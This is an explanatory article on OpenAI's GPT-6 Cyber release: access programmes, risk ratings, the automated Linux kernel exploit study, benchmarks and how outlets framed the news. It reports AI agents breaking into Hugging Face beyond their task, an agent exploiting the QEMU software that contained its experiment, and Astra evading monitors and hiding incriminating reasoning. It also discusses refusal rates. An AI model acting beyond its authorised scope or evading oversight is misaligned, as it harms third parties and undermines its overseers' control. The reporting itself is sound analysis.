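# How the press and the security community reacted to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber

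## What OpenAI released, and to whom

GPT-6 Cyber is an AI model for security research. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 November 2026 to a small number of approved customers. It is a version of the company's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, further trained to find software flaws that an attacker could use and, according to the launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to develop fixes for them. The customer list was short because of the worry, described by Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

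News outlets presented the model both as a help to defenders and as a danger. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already struggling with the number of flaws that AI finds. To weigh these reactions, readers need to know some terms and which OpenAI model got which safety rating and when, since the models have similar names and came out within months of each other.

### One flaw, from discovery to fix

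Suppose a small open-source program called Tidylog organizes log files on Linux servers. It runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. Any user can ask Tidylog to add a line to one of their own files. Tidylog checks that the user owns the file, then writes the line. Between the check and the write, the user can replace the file with a link to the machine's list of accounts, and Tidylog will add the line there instead.

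That gap is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that someone can use to break the software's security. A script that makes the swap at the right instant and adds a new account with root powers is an **exploit**. The attacker starts with an ordinary account and ends with full control, which makes this a **local privilege escalation**. "Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the server. An outsider could use the flaw as a second step, after getting in with a stolen password or through a hole in some other program.

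The flaw in Tidylog is a **zero-day** as long as its makers don't know about it, and no fix exists. A researcher who finds it could publish at once, but users and attackers would then learn of it on the same day. Under **coordinated disclosure**, she instead writes privately to the **maintainer**, the person who reviews changes to Tidylog and publishes its releases, and both keep the flaw secret (under embargo) until a fix is ready. The maintainer of a project this size is probably unpaid and reads the report in the evening.

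His first job is **triage**, which means deciding whether the report describes a real vulnerability and how urgent it is. He has to reproduce the swap and work out which versions have the gap. A mistaken report can take him as much time as a correct one, because he has to do this work to tell them apart. If the flaw is real, he writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else, and publishes a new version. The flaw also gets a **CVE**, a public identifier that lets everyone know they are discussing the same flaw. Linux distributors then repackage the new version for administrators, some of whom install it within hours while others never do.

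Once a fix is public, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the vulnerability, so servers that have not updated are in more danger than before. The **patch load** is the work of assessing vulnerabilities and of writing, releasing and installing the fixes. A model that finds ten vulnerabilities in an afternoon has done the researcher's part for all ten, but even if it also drafts the fixes, somebody has to check and release them.

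*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model found two previously unknown flaws. In the first, V8 skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The attacker needed the second flaw to escape the sandbox, the walled-off area that V8 maintains to contain such errors. Security researchers call flaws combined like this an exploit chain. OpenAI's staff confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the bug under the number CVE-2026-15903.

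### From April to November 2026

GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year. The order of events matters for reading the coverage:

- **April.** OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Cyber, its first model of this kind, to security professionals who applied for it.
- **June.** GPT-5.5 Cyber followed. CyberMaterial reported that an updated version went to about 30 partner organisations, after an earlier preview for selected defenders.
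- **July.** AI agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while pursuing a task they had been set.
- **7 August.** In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the top level of its risk scale for cybersecurity.
- **10 August.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber, one level lower on that scale.
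- **3 September.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the general public and confirmed the top rating.
- **24 September.** Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported in Fortune that a new cyber model was weeks away and that a limited number of customers were already testing it.
- **4 November.** OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which turned up 948 local privilege escalation flaws for $1.2 million in computing charges.
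- **5 November.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber.

The Linux study may have used GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI's summary refers only to "our cyber model". Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, described the model as unreleased on the day of the launch, which makes GPT-6 Cyber a natural guess. The kernel work was not entirely new in November. OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber had found more than 400 privilege escalation flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system, which it did not identify.

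### What High and Critical mean

The risk scale is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in December 2023. It sets levels of dangerous capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so that OpenAI can plan precautions before a model reaches them. The two levels that matter here are High and, above it, Critical.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Finding many bugs in neglected software would not meet either criterion.

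The GPT-5.6 family shows roughly what High meant in practice. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI reported that two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits but did not complete whole attacks on their own in testing. GPT-5.6 Cyber did better than Sol on some of the specialised tasks it was trained for, but OpenAI judged that it still fell short of Critical.

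OpenAI later released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the company's first Critical model and the most capable one it had ever deployed broadly. A model with this top rating can therefore still be released, but with heavier precautions. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, encrypted its saved copies, and began monitoring everything the model does, including its written reasoning. In August the company also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

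GPT-6 Cyber was the second model to be rated Critical, two months after Astra, which far more people could already use. GPT-5.6 Cyber had been rated High. Irregular, an outside security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI assigns these ratings to its own models, and they describe what a model could do given the right tools and access, not the number of attacks.

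### Why there is a separate cyber model

Astra was already Critical and already on sale. The cyber version has extra training on security tasks and handles refusals differently.

Attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. One of the requests OpenAI published in August was for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the Chrome cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. A thief could use it to take over accounts, and a tester hired by a company to attack its own laptops would want it to show what a thief could take. The wording of the request doesn't reveal which of them is asking, so a model for the general public has to refuse both. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 Cyber refused the request, while GPT-5.6 Cyber answered it.

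Defenders had been complaining for some time about models refusing their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes high refusal rates across the leading models, not just OpenAI's. To measure the problem, OpenAI compiled requests for advanced offensive work, such as building exploit chains or bypassing login checks, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of them, the June model GPT-5.5 Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%.

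A screening system can block a request before or after the model handles it, and the model itself is trained to decline certain work whatever the screening allows. When OpenAI switched off the screening for approved defenders, Sol's completion rate rose from 1.5% to 2.0%. Nearly all the resistance to this kind of request therefore came from the model itself, and removing it meant training a different model.

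These percentages measure how willing a model is to comply. A model that complies with 95% of requests may still produce exploits that fail. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding flaws and writing them up, plain Sol beat GPT-5.6 Cyber, which tended to write shorter, less detailed reports. OpenAI also chose the requests from categories that had drawn complaints about refusals. The percentages are good evidence of what the cyber model unlocks, but they are weak evidence of how often Sol refuses to help a defender with ordinary work.

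### Who got access, and on what terms

OpenAI handles access through a programme called Daybreak, which since August has had two levels.

**Daybreak Blue** is for defensive work: reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes hold. Its members use OpenAI's general models with the outer screening relaxed, and OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. **Daybreak Red** is for offensive testing of systems the customer has permission to attack, and it provides the cyber models. Daybreak members need separate approval to use those models, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI also lets some large firms, including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, build Daybreak models into the security products and services they sell, so the models also affect organisations that have no direct access to them.

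Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that the model went first to a select group of Red customers on 5 November, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI gave all Red customers access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. It also set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure and offered early access to Astra, through Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

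OpenAI relies much more on knowing the customer for its cyber models than for its ordinary models, where its protections apply to each request. It verifies customers' identities, makes them sign legal statements about their use of the model, and restricts what they may use it for. Since 1 September, individual account holders have had to use hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. Customers can use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API or through Codex, its coding agent. By default, API requests must come from a network that OpenAI has approved.

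Those rules deal with the wrong person using the model. The Hugging Face break-in was a different problem, because the agents were OpenAI's own and nobody had told them to attack the site. OpenAI responded mainly by training GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and in the company's own test the model strayed far less often than its predecessor. Much of the rest is up to the customer. In August OpenAI "strongly encouraged" Codex users to switch on automatic review of risky actions, and it listed running the model in a sealed environment as good practice.

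Monitoring is supposed to catch what other safeguards miss, but OpenAI's own safety overview for Astra gives some reason for caution. It found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The overview also found that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries, so these results show a weakness in the monitoring, not a sign that the model is trying to escape control. GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra and probably inherited some of the same ability to evade monitors.

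OpenAI's rivals had settled on similar arrangements by then. When Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of September, it gave vetted defenders access first. A week later, Anthropic merged its Project Glasswing programme into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access.

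## OpenAI's own tests and what they can show

Most articles about GPT-6 Cyber repeat the same few figures, almost all of which come from OpenAI. The best known is 948, the number of Linux kernel flaws that the company's automated search turned into working root exploits. The others are 81 new Firefox flaws, a score of 48.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark, and a score of 99.93% for staying within authorised targets. A count of flaws in a real kernel is a different kind of evidence from a benchmark score, so it helps to know how OpenAI got each figure.

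### How the Linux search worked

OpenAI built a pipeline in which groups of AI agents work in sequence, each group passing its results to the next. The stages are discovery, validation, exploitability assessment and patch generation. Tidylog, the invented log program, can illustrate what each stage does, though the kernel is vastly larger.

Discovery starts with scout agents, which look for parts of the code worth a closer read. In Tidylog, they would probably pick the few functions that write to users' files with root privileges. In the kernel, they cut the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), an article on a Russian open-source news site. Analyst agents then read the selected code and flag anything suspicious, such as Tidylog's gap between the ownership check and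 the write.

At this point the system has only identified possible flaws. To validate them, agents start virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the real one, and try to trigger each flaw. With Tidylog, they would have to add a line to a file that the user doesn't own. This step filters out code that looks wrong but does no harm. OpenAI counts the 1,724 flaws that passed it as reproduced.

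Many genuine flaws only crash a machine, so other agents try to turn each flaw into root access while the usual defences are on. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, names two of these defences. KASLR puts the kernel at a different place in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. SMEP stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. OpenNET names two more, which limit how the kernel reads and copies data from ordinary programs. It also reports that the tests ran on typical Linux distributions.

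In the last stage, agents draft a patch for each exploited flaw, and people then check every exploit and patch. The human check matters more for the patches, because a patch can stop the exploit it was written for and still be wrong, while testers can confirm that an exploit works by seeing whether it gives them root.

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested this with two earlier models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without otherwise breaking the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some of the vulnerable paths but missed others, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model, and six hard cases don't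 establish a failure rate for kernel patches in general. Still, the study is a good reason to treat the 948 patches as drafts until someone who knows the code has accepted them.

### Which model did the work

The reports disagree about which model produced the exploits. Kovacs attributes them to an unreleased cyber model, Shao credits GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI's summary of the study doesn't name the model, but the launch announcement does. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with both the 1,724 reproduced flaws and the 948 exploits. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which draws on Axios, agrees but words the claim more carefully, saying the model "helped" an automated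 system find and exploit the flaws.

GPT-5.6 Cyber doesn't fit Kovacs's description either, since OpenAI had released it in August. GPT-6 Cyber almost certainly did the work. OpenAI's study has a section on how stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so OpenNET may have taken its names from a comparison with older models, but that is a guess.

### What the Linux figures add up to

The pipeline gained root with 948 of the 1,724 flaws it reproduced, or 55%. OpenNET also reports exploits for 291 flaws that leak information from the kernel, which is less serious than root access but can help an attacker gain it. A flaw without an exploit may still be dangerous, because the agents may have stopped too early and a later model might succeed.

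Shao reports that 588 of the 948 exploited flaws were new and that the other 360, or 38%, were already known. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, puts the share under public discussion at a third. The two figures are close enough that they may describe the same group of flaws or overlapping ones.

The 588 are the better measure of discovery, because a model can come across a known flaw in its training data or in a public discussion, which takes less skill than finding it in the code. The 360 suggest that separate searches often find the same flaws. If so, an attacker with a capable model could find some of the 588 too.

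The run cost about $1.21 million in API charges, the fees a customer would pay to use the model. Dividing the whole bill, including the dead ends, by the results gives:

| What the money bought | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | about $700 |
| Working root exploits | 948 | about $1,280 |
| Root exploits for previously unknown flaws | 588 | about $2,060 |

OpenNET compares the middle figure with the $20,000 to $70,000 that the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay for one such exploit, and gets a ratio of between 16 and 55. The comparison somewhat understates the model's cost, because a prize has to compensate a skilled person for their time, whereas the API bill leaves out the labour of the people who built the pipeline and checked its output. If checking one exploit and its patch took half a day, checking all 948 would take one person about two working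 years. Even with a generous allowance for labour, though, the cost per exploit is low, and a second run would avoid much of the cost of building the pipeline.

The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 Linux vulnerabilities in a July study. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, or 5.7 times as many. Bot Mutiny reports that both models used the same research harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions, so a better harness can't explain the increase. But the models may have had different compute budgets, and a model that runs for longer will usually find more vulnerabilities.

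A moderate improvement in the model can produce a very large increase in the number of exploits, so 5.7 times as many exploits does not mean that the model is 5.7 times as good at any one thing. A flaw has to pass through several steps before it counts: a scout picks the right code, an analyst notices the problem, another agent reproduces it, and another builds the exploit. Gains at each step multiply. If GPT-6 Cyber were 1.55 times as likely as Sol to succeed at each of those four steps, it would produce about 5.8 times as many exploits. The real gains were surely less even across the steps.

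An intermediate model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had found over 400 privilege escalation flaws in an unnamed kernel by August. If that kernel was Linux, a good part of the rise from 166 to 948 came before GPT-6 Cyber. The August count may be based on a looser standard, since a flaw that can lead to root is not quite the same as a working exploit.

### The result on hardened machines

In Google's kernelCTF contest, researchers try to break into Linux machines that the company has set up defensively, so that an ordinary user can reach relatively little of the kernel's code. When OpenAI tried its exploits in this setup, 21 of them gained root and 25 leaked information, according to OpenNET.

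About 2% of the 948 root exploits carried over to Google's setup. Most of the others presumably depend on weaker protections or on parts of the kernel that Google's setup puts out of reach. The kernel contains code for a huge range of hardware and features, and no single machine uses all of it, so a server administrator who switches off what isn't needed removes many flaws without having to know about them. The figure of 948 describes the condition of the kernel's code as a whole, and the danger to a particular machine depends on how its owner has set it up.

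But 21 is still a lot, since an attacker needs only one working exploit. OpenNET notes that contestants had demonstrated 26 privilege escalations in kernelCTF in all of 2026, so one automated run came close to the year's total. The 26 doesn't measure what human experts could do with $1.2 million, though, because contestants are trying to win prizes and have no reason to find every flaw.

Dividing the total cost among the 21 alone gives about $58,000 each, which is within the range of the contest prizes. This calculation is harsh because OpenAI was searching the kernel broadly, and a search aimed at Google's setup might have cost much less. Still, the claim that exploits now cost about a thousand dollars depends heavily on the target.

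### Firefox

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. According to Bot Mutiny, Mozilla gave a high severity rating to 81 new flaws that the model had found and backed up with evidence and repeatable tests. The model also showed that 30 already known bugs were more dangerous than they had seemed.

Mozilla, an outside organisation, reviewed these results and decided how severe the flaws were. OpenAI has an interest in making its findings sound serious, but Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate flaws in its own browser. The 81 findings are therefore some of the firmest evidence in the release. Mozilla's developers also took the reports seriously enough to start shipping fixes soon after receiving them.

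The figure is narrower than the Linux one in other ways. A repeatable test proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer through its browser, as in the V8 case from the summer. The figure of 81 also comes without the cost of the work or the number of reports that Mozilla rejected or rated lower. It shows that the model can find serious flaws in a mature, heavily tested program, but not how efficiently it does so.

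### ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit that lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target. It doesn't test whether the agent can find vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 48.5% of cases, about one and a half times the 32.1% rate of GPT-5.6 Cyber, but it still failed in slightly more than half.

*ExploitGym* describes the benchmark, whose cases include flaws in the Linux kernel. The designers vary the security protections on each case to see how much the protections help. In their trials, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Those counts aren't comparable with the 48.5%, because by August OpenAI was running its own version of the benchmark in sealed environments with strict monitoring.

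Small choices in the setup can change results like these. In ExploitBench, a harder test, the agent must turn a flaw in V8 into a full exploit while more of the browser's defences stay on. Under OpenAI's usual limit of 300 turns, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialist GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit to 600. Because attackers set their own limits, a benchmark score is best for comparing models under identical conditions and is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker with a large budget would succeed.

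### Staying within scope

On OpenAI's test of staying within authorised targets, GPT-6 Cyber scored 99.93% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 94.49%.

GPT-5.6 Cyber strayed in 5.51% of attempts, or about one in 18. The rate for GPT-6 Cyber was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, which is nearly 80 times lower.

That is a big improvement, if it holds up. A rate this low rests on very few failures unless the test is very large. Suppose OpenAI ran 1,400 attempts and saw one failure. By the usual statistical standard, the true rate could be as high as about one in 250. That rate would still be far better than the old model's, but the "80 times" figure would be little more than a rough guess.

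The number of agents also matters, and a search like the Linux one runs a great many. At 0.07%, a job with 10,000 separate agent tasks would produce about seven cases of straying, compared with about 550 for the older model. A person could investigate all seven, but a single case was enough to cause trouble at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test in which the model works on a difficult ExploitGym problem with a honeypot available, a target left exposed on purpose. A model that can't solve the problem honestly has a reason to attack the honeypot, and it passes if it declines. The scope test for GPT-6 Cyber may well use the same idea. The design is sensible, but it covers only a temptation that the testers anticipated, and a capable model might recognise the honeypot as a test.

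According to OpenNET, an agent in the Linux study was working on a flaw in the kernel code that handles requests from programs, but its attempts kept crashing. It traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the software that simulated the machine and isolated the experiment, and added that bug to its report. An agent in the next stage then wrote an exploit for the QEMU bug.

Reporting the QEMU bug was useful, but writing the exploit is harder to judge, because the agents were supposed to be searching the kernel and QEMU was part of what contained the experiment. They seem to have been following the pipeline's instructions, which were to check whether each reported flaw was exploitable. They did this without being tempted with a forbidden target. A customer whose instructions are slightly too broad could get the same result from a model that scores 99.93%.

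### What OpenAI can't settle by testing its own model

OpenAI chose the targets, the budget and which results to publish. Linux and Firefox are both open source, so the agents could read all the code. Much important software is closed source, and attackers or testers have to work from the finished program, which is slower. The 948 exploits came from one run, and a company selling a product has good reason to publish a good run before a bad one. These limits don't make the figures wrong, but they do make them a poor basis for predicting what the agents would find with the same $1.2 million in, say, a hospital's records system.

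Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because few people have the model and publishing the exploits before users have installed fixes would be reckless. This will become less of a problem for Linux and Firefox as the fixes become public, since anyone who knows the code will then be able to see whether the flaws were real and how serious they were. A benchmark percentage never gets that kind of outside check, so the counts of real flaws deserve more weight than the ExploitGym score, even though the benchmark is the more controlled experiment.

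The Linux study mainly compares OpenAI's own models, and it shows that GPT-6 Cyber finds more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. To learn how much it adds to what defenders and attackers could already do, someone would have to test a team of human experts, or a rival company's model, on the same code with the same budget. Some of the 948 may be the result of spending over a million dollars on a thorough search of the kernel, which few people had done before.

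Finally, OpenAI's agents worked in easier conditions than real attackers face. They could crash their virtual machines as often as they liked, and no defender was trying to detect them. Real attackers have to get onto the machine and remain unnoticed while they work. Laboratory results can show that an attack is possible and roughly what it costs to prepare, but only records of real attacks can show how often criminals do it.

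### Irregular's tests of the base model

An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, fills some of these gaps. It tests Astra, not GPT-6 Cyber, so the evidence is indirect, but still fairly good because Irregular found the two models to be close. OpenAI sees a larger difference and rates GPT-6 Cyber as better than Astra at most security work.

In Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, a model tries to break into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets an objective that the testers can verify, and it has to discover a new vulnerability or make a known one work in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%.

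Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands by expected difficulty. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the bands evidently don't reliably predict how difficult a challenge will be for an AI model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top band, Elite.

The lab adds a few examples with the details removed. In one, Astra found a flaw in a widely deployed open-source database and wrote an exploit that runs commands on the server. This is in one respect more worrying than the Linux exploits, because the attacker needs only network access to the server, not an account on it. In another, Astra took over part of a common browser, but only with the browser's sandbox switched off, so a real attacker would have needed a further flaw to escape the sandbox. The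 third was a phone flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

The jump from Sol to Astra also looks larger than the one from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the older GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities Sol found, and that Sol cost about the same or slightly more per success. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed, and its successful runs were substantially cheaper, assuming equal prices.

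How big the improvement looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Run by | Earlier model | Newer model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Linux root exploits | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 | 5.7 |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 1.5 |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | 2.5 |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% | 2.2 |
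| Evasion tasks | Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% | GPT-6 Astra: 52% | 1.0 |

Some of the spread comes from how the tests are scored, since a percentage can't go above 100 but a count of flaws can keep rising as long as there are flaws to find. The result in the last row is probably real, though, and it is relevant to fears of AI-driven attacks. Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evasion.

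Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanks the company for its openness, so this was a cooperative exercise, not an audit. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, even though its definition of that rating concerns such well-defended systems.

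Both judgements can be reasonable. OpenAI has reason to rate its models cautiously, since a model that fails in a limited test may succeed with more time or better tools. The 21 exploits that worked in Google's setup also suggest that GPT-6 Cyber can get through at least one hardened system. But the definition requires many such systems, and the Linux result covers one kernel. The published tests are strong evidence that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software at low cost, and weaker evidence that it can do so against the best-defended targets.

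## How news outlets framed the release

Reporters covering GPT-6 Cyber had nearly the same material. Few people outside OpenAI had used the model, and most of the figures came from the Linux study and launch announcement that the company published on its website on 4 and 5 November. The articles differ mostly in what they put first, what they leave out and how closely they keep to OpenAI's wording. Shao's report in Fortune has "growing alarm" in its headline. Riley, writing for the business technology site SiliconANGLE, stressed the model's training to stay within authorised targets. TechRadar ran Fadilpašić's article with the headline claim that the model had found and patched nearly a thousand Linux flaws, although kernel developers had fixed only a small share of them when the study ended.

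### How OpenAI presented its work

OpenAI titled the launch announcement "Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents". "Aligned" is the industry's word for a model that does what its developers and users intend. In the opening sentence, OpenAI promises a model that is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and more reliable at staying within a researcher's limits. Neither the title nor that sentence mentions attackers or the Critical rating.

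OpenAI called the Linux study *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The hardware site HotHardware ran Leong's article on it as *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Both titles refer to the same 948 flaws, and neither is quite right. OpenAI counted the flaws as closed paths, though most were still open at the end of the study. HotHardware counted them as ways in, but OpenAI's agents didn't create any new ones, because the flaws were already in the kernel.

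### Fortune's two stories

Fortune first covered the model in September, as business news. Forlini compared OpenAI's plan with its existing pairing of the ChatGPT product and the GPT models. Neither the headline nor the summary below it mentions attacks.

Six weeks later, Shao reported the release "amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber attacks". According to the page summary, the model could "supercharge" such attacks if it fell into the wrong hands.

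The article is calmer than its headline. It doesn't repeat the word "supercharge", and it mentions the risk of misuse in only one sentence, in the second paragraph. Later, Shao explains why attackers and professional testers use the same methods. Nobody in the article is alarmed, and it describes no attacks. The headline isn't false, since "amid" links the release to the alarm without claiming that either caused the other. But the article doesn't help readers judge whether the alarm is justified.

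Three of the article's eleven paragraphs are about the market. Gartner, a research firm, forecast in September that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double 2025's $25.9 billion. OpenAI wants a share of that spending and has hired a chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, who comes from the cybersecurity software business. His photograph appears at the top of the article. Google used to emphasise a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly, but it now also offers vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cyber restrictions.

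This background is the most useful part of the article. A business that worries about AI-driven attacks is a likely customer for AI-driven defence, so the alarming headline also helps OpenAI sell the product. That is a reason to have OpenAI's figures checked independently, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Security and technology sites

The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the discussion forum Hacker News, published *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). The headline leads with the Firefox and Linux results. The article opens with OpenAI's own description of the model as a major step forward and attributes the main test results to the company. Its coverage of attackers is mostly one sentence about criminals who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. It also describes three incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, in which Astra or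 an internal research model misbehaved between July and October.

The Hacker News also reported that, from 29 November, OpenAI planned to use content from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even for users who had switched off the general setting that allows this. Researchers may want to know this before they examine an unfixed flaw in such a session.

Riley's headline is the closest to OpenAI's framing. Riley presents GPT-6 Cyber as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and confirms that the 99.93% figure comes from a honeypot test, which placed deliberately weak services around a hard ExploitGym problem. When OpenAI added its safety instructions, the "observed" rate of straying fell to zero. The qualifier "observed" is appropriate because a test with no failures can't prove that the true rate is zero.

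Despite the friendly headline, Riley included more evidence that complicates OpenAI's account than Shao did. Riley reported Irregular's finding that the model was broadly comparable with Astra, and added that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The article also mentioned that Astra had received the Critical rating in September. It gave readers a better idea of the model's limits, though it left out the best-known result, the 948 Linux exploits.

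eSecurity Planet, another trade site, changed its emphasis between the summer and the autumn. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, described the previous model's work as defensive, including the development of exploit chains. The same work counts as offensive under OpenAI's own division between Daybreak Red and Blue. "Defensive" makes sense as a description of why a customer builds an exploit, but it hides what the customer is building.

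In November, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) carried the subtitle "Stronger Exploits, Tighter Safeguards", which gives attack and defence equal space and matches the two halves of OpenAI's announcement. "Tighter safeguards" fairly describes how well the model stays within scope, but it could mislead readers about refusals, since OpenAI trains its cyber models to refuse less than its general ones. GPT-6 Cyber would refuse an approved customer with bad intentions less often than Astra would.

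In August, Axios had emphasized that OpenAI was loosening the rules for trusted users. Its headline called GPT-5.6 Cyber "less-restricted", and the article said the release came just days after OpenAI had delayed Astra over its hacking abilities. Jungco's article, published two days later, presented the model as a tool for defensive testing, which was also accurate.

### The rating as news

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) opens with the model's Critical rating and links it to the restricted access. The rating only partly explains the restrictions, since Astra has the same rating without the same restrictions.

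The Preparedness Framework uses "critical" to describe what a model can do, while security researchers use it for the severity of a flaw and governments use it for infrastructure such as power stations. Within a few paragraphs, The Hacker News uses it for both the model's rating and a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, that scored 9.2 on the usual ten-point severity scale. A hurried reader could easily take "a Critical model" to mean a model with a serious defect.

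Yicai's *OpenAI推出GPT-6 Cyber，其网络安全评级为“关键”级* (2026), a two-sentence item from a Chinese financial news service, also leads with the rating. The headline's word for the rating, *guanjian*, usually means "key" or "crucial", which suggests importance more than danger. The item is reasonably balanced for its length. Its first sentence describes a model built to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and its second gives OpenAI's explanation that it wants researchers to fix flaws before attackers reach them.

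### Coverage of the Linux study

The articles differ partly because of when they appeared. On 5 November, the Russian site SecurityLab published its report on the Linux study at 3:27 a.m. New York time. TechRadar followed at 10:15 a.m. and HotHardware at 11:25 a.m. Fortune reported the release of GPT-6 Cyber at 12:01 p.m. The three earlier articles could therefore describe the exploits but not the product, its access rules or the test of whether it stayed in scope.

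SecurityWeek published Kovacs's article at 12:32 under the headline *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. The summary called the model "unreleased", which was probably correct when Kovacs wrote it, but the model had been released about half an hour before the article appeared.

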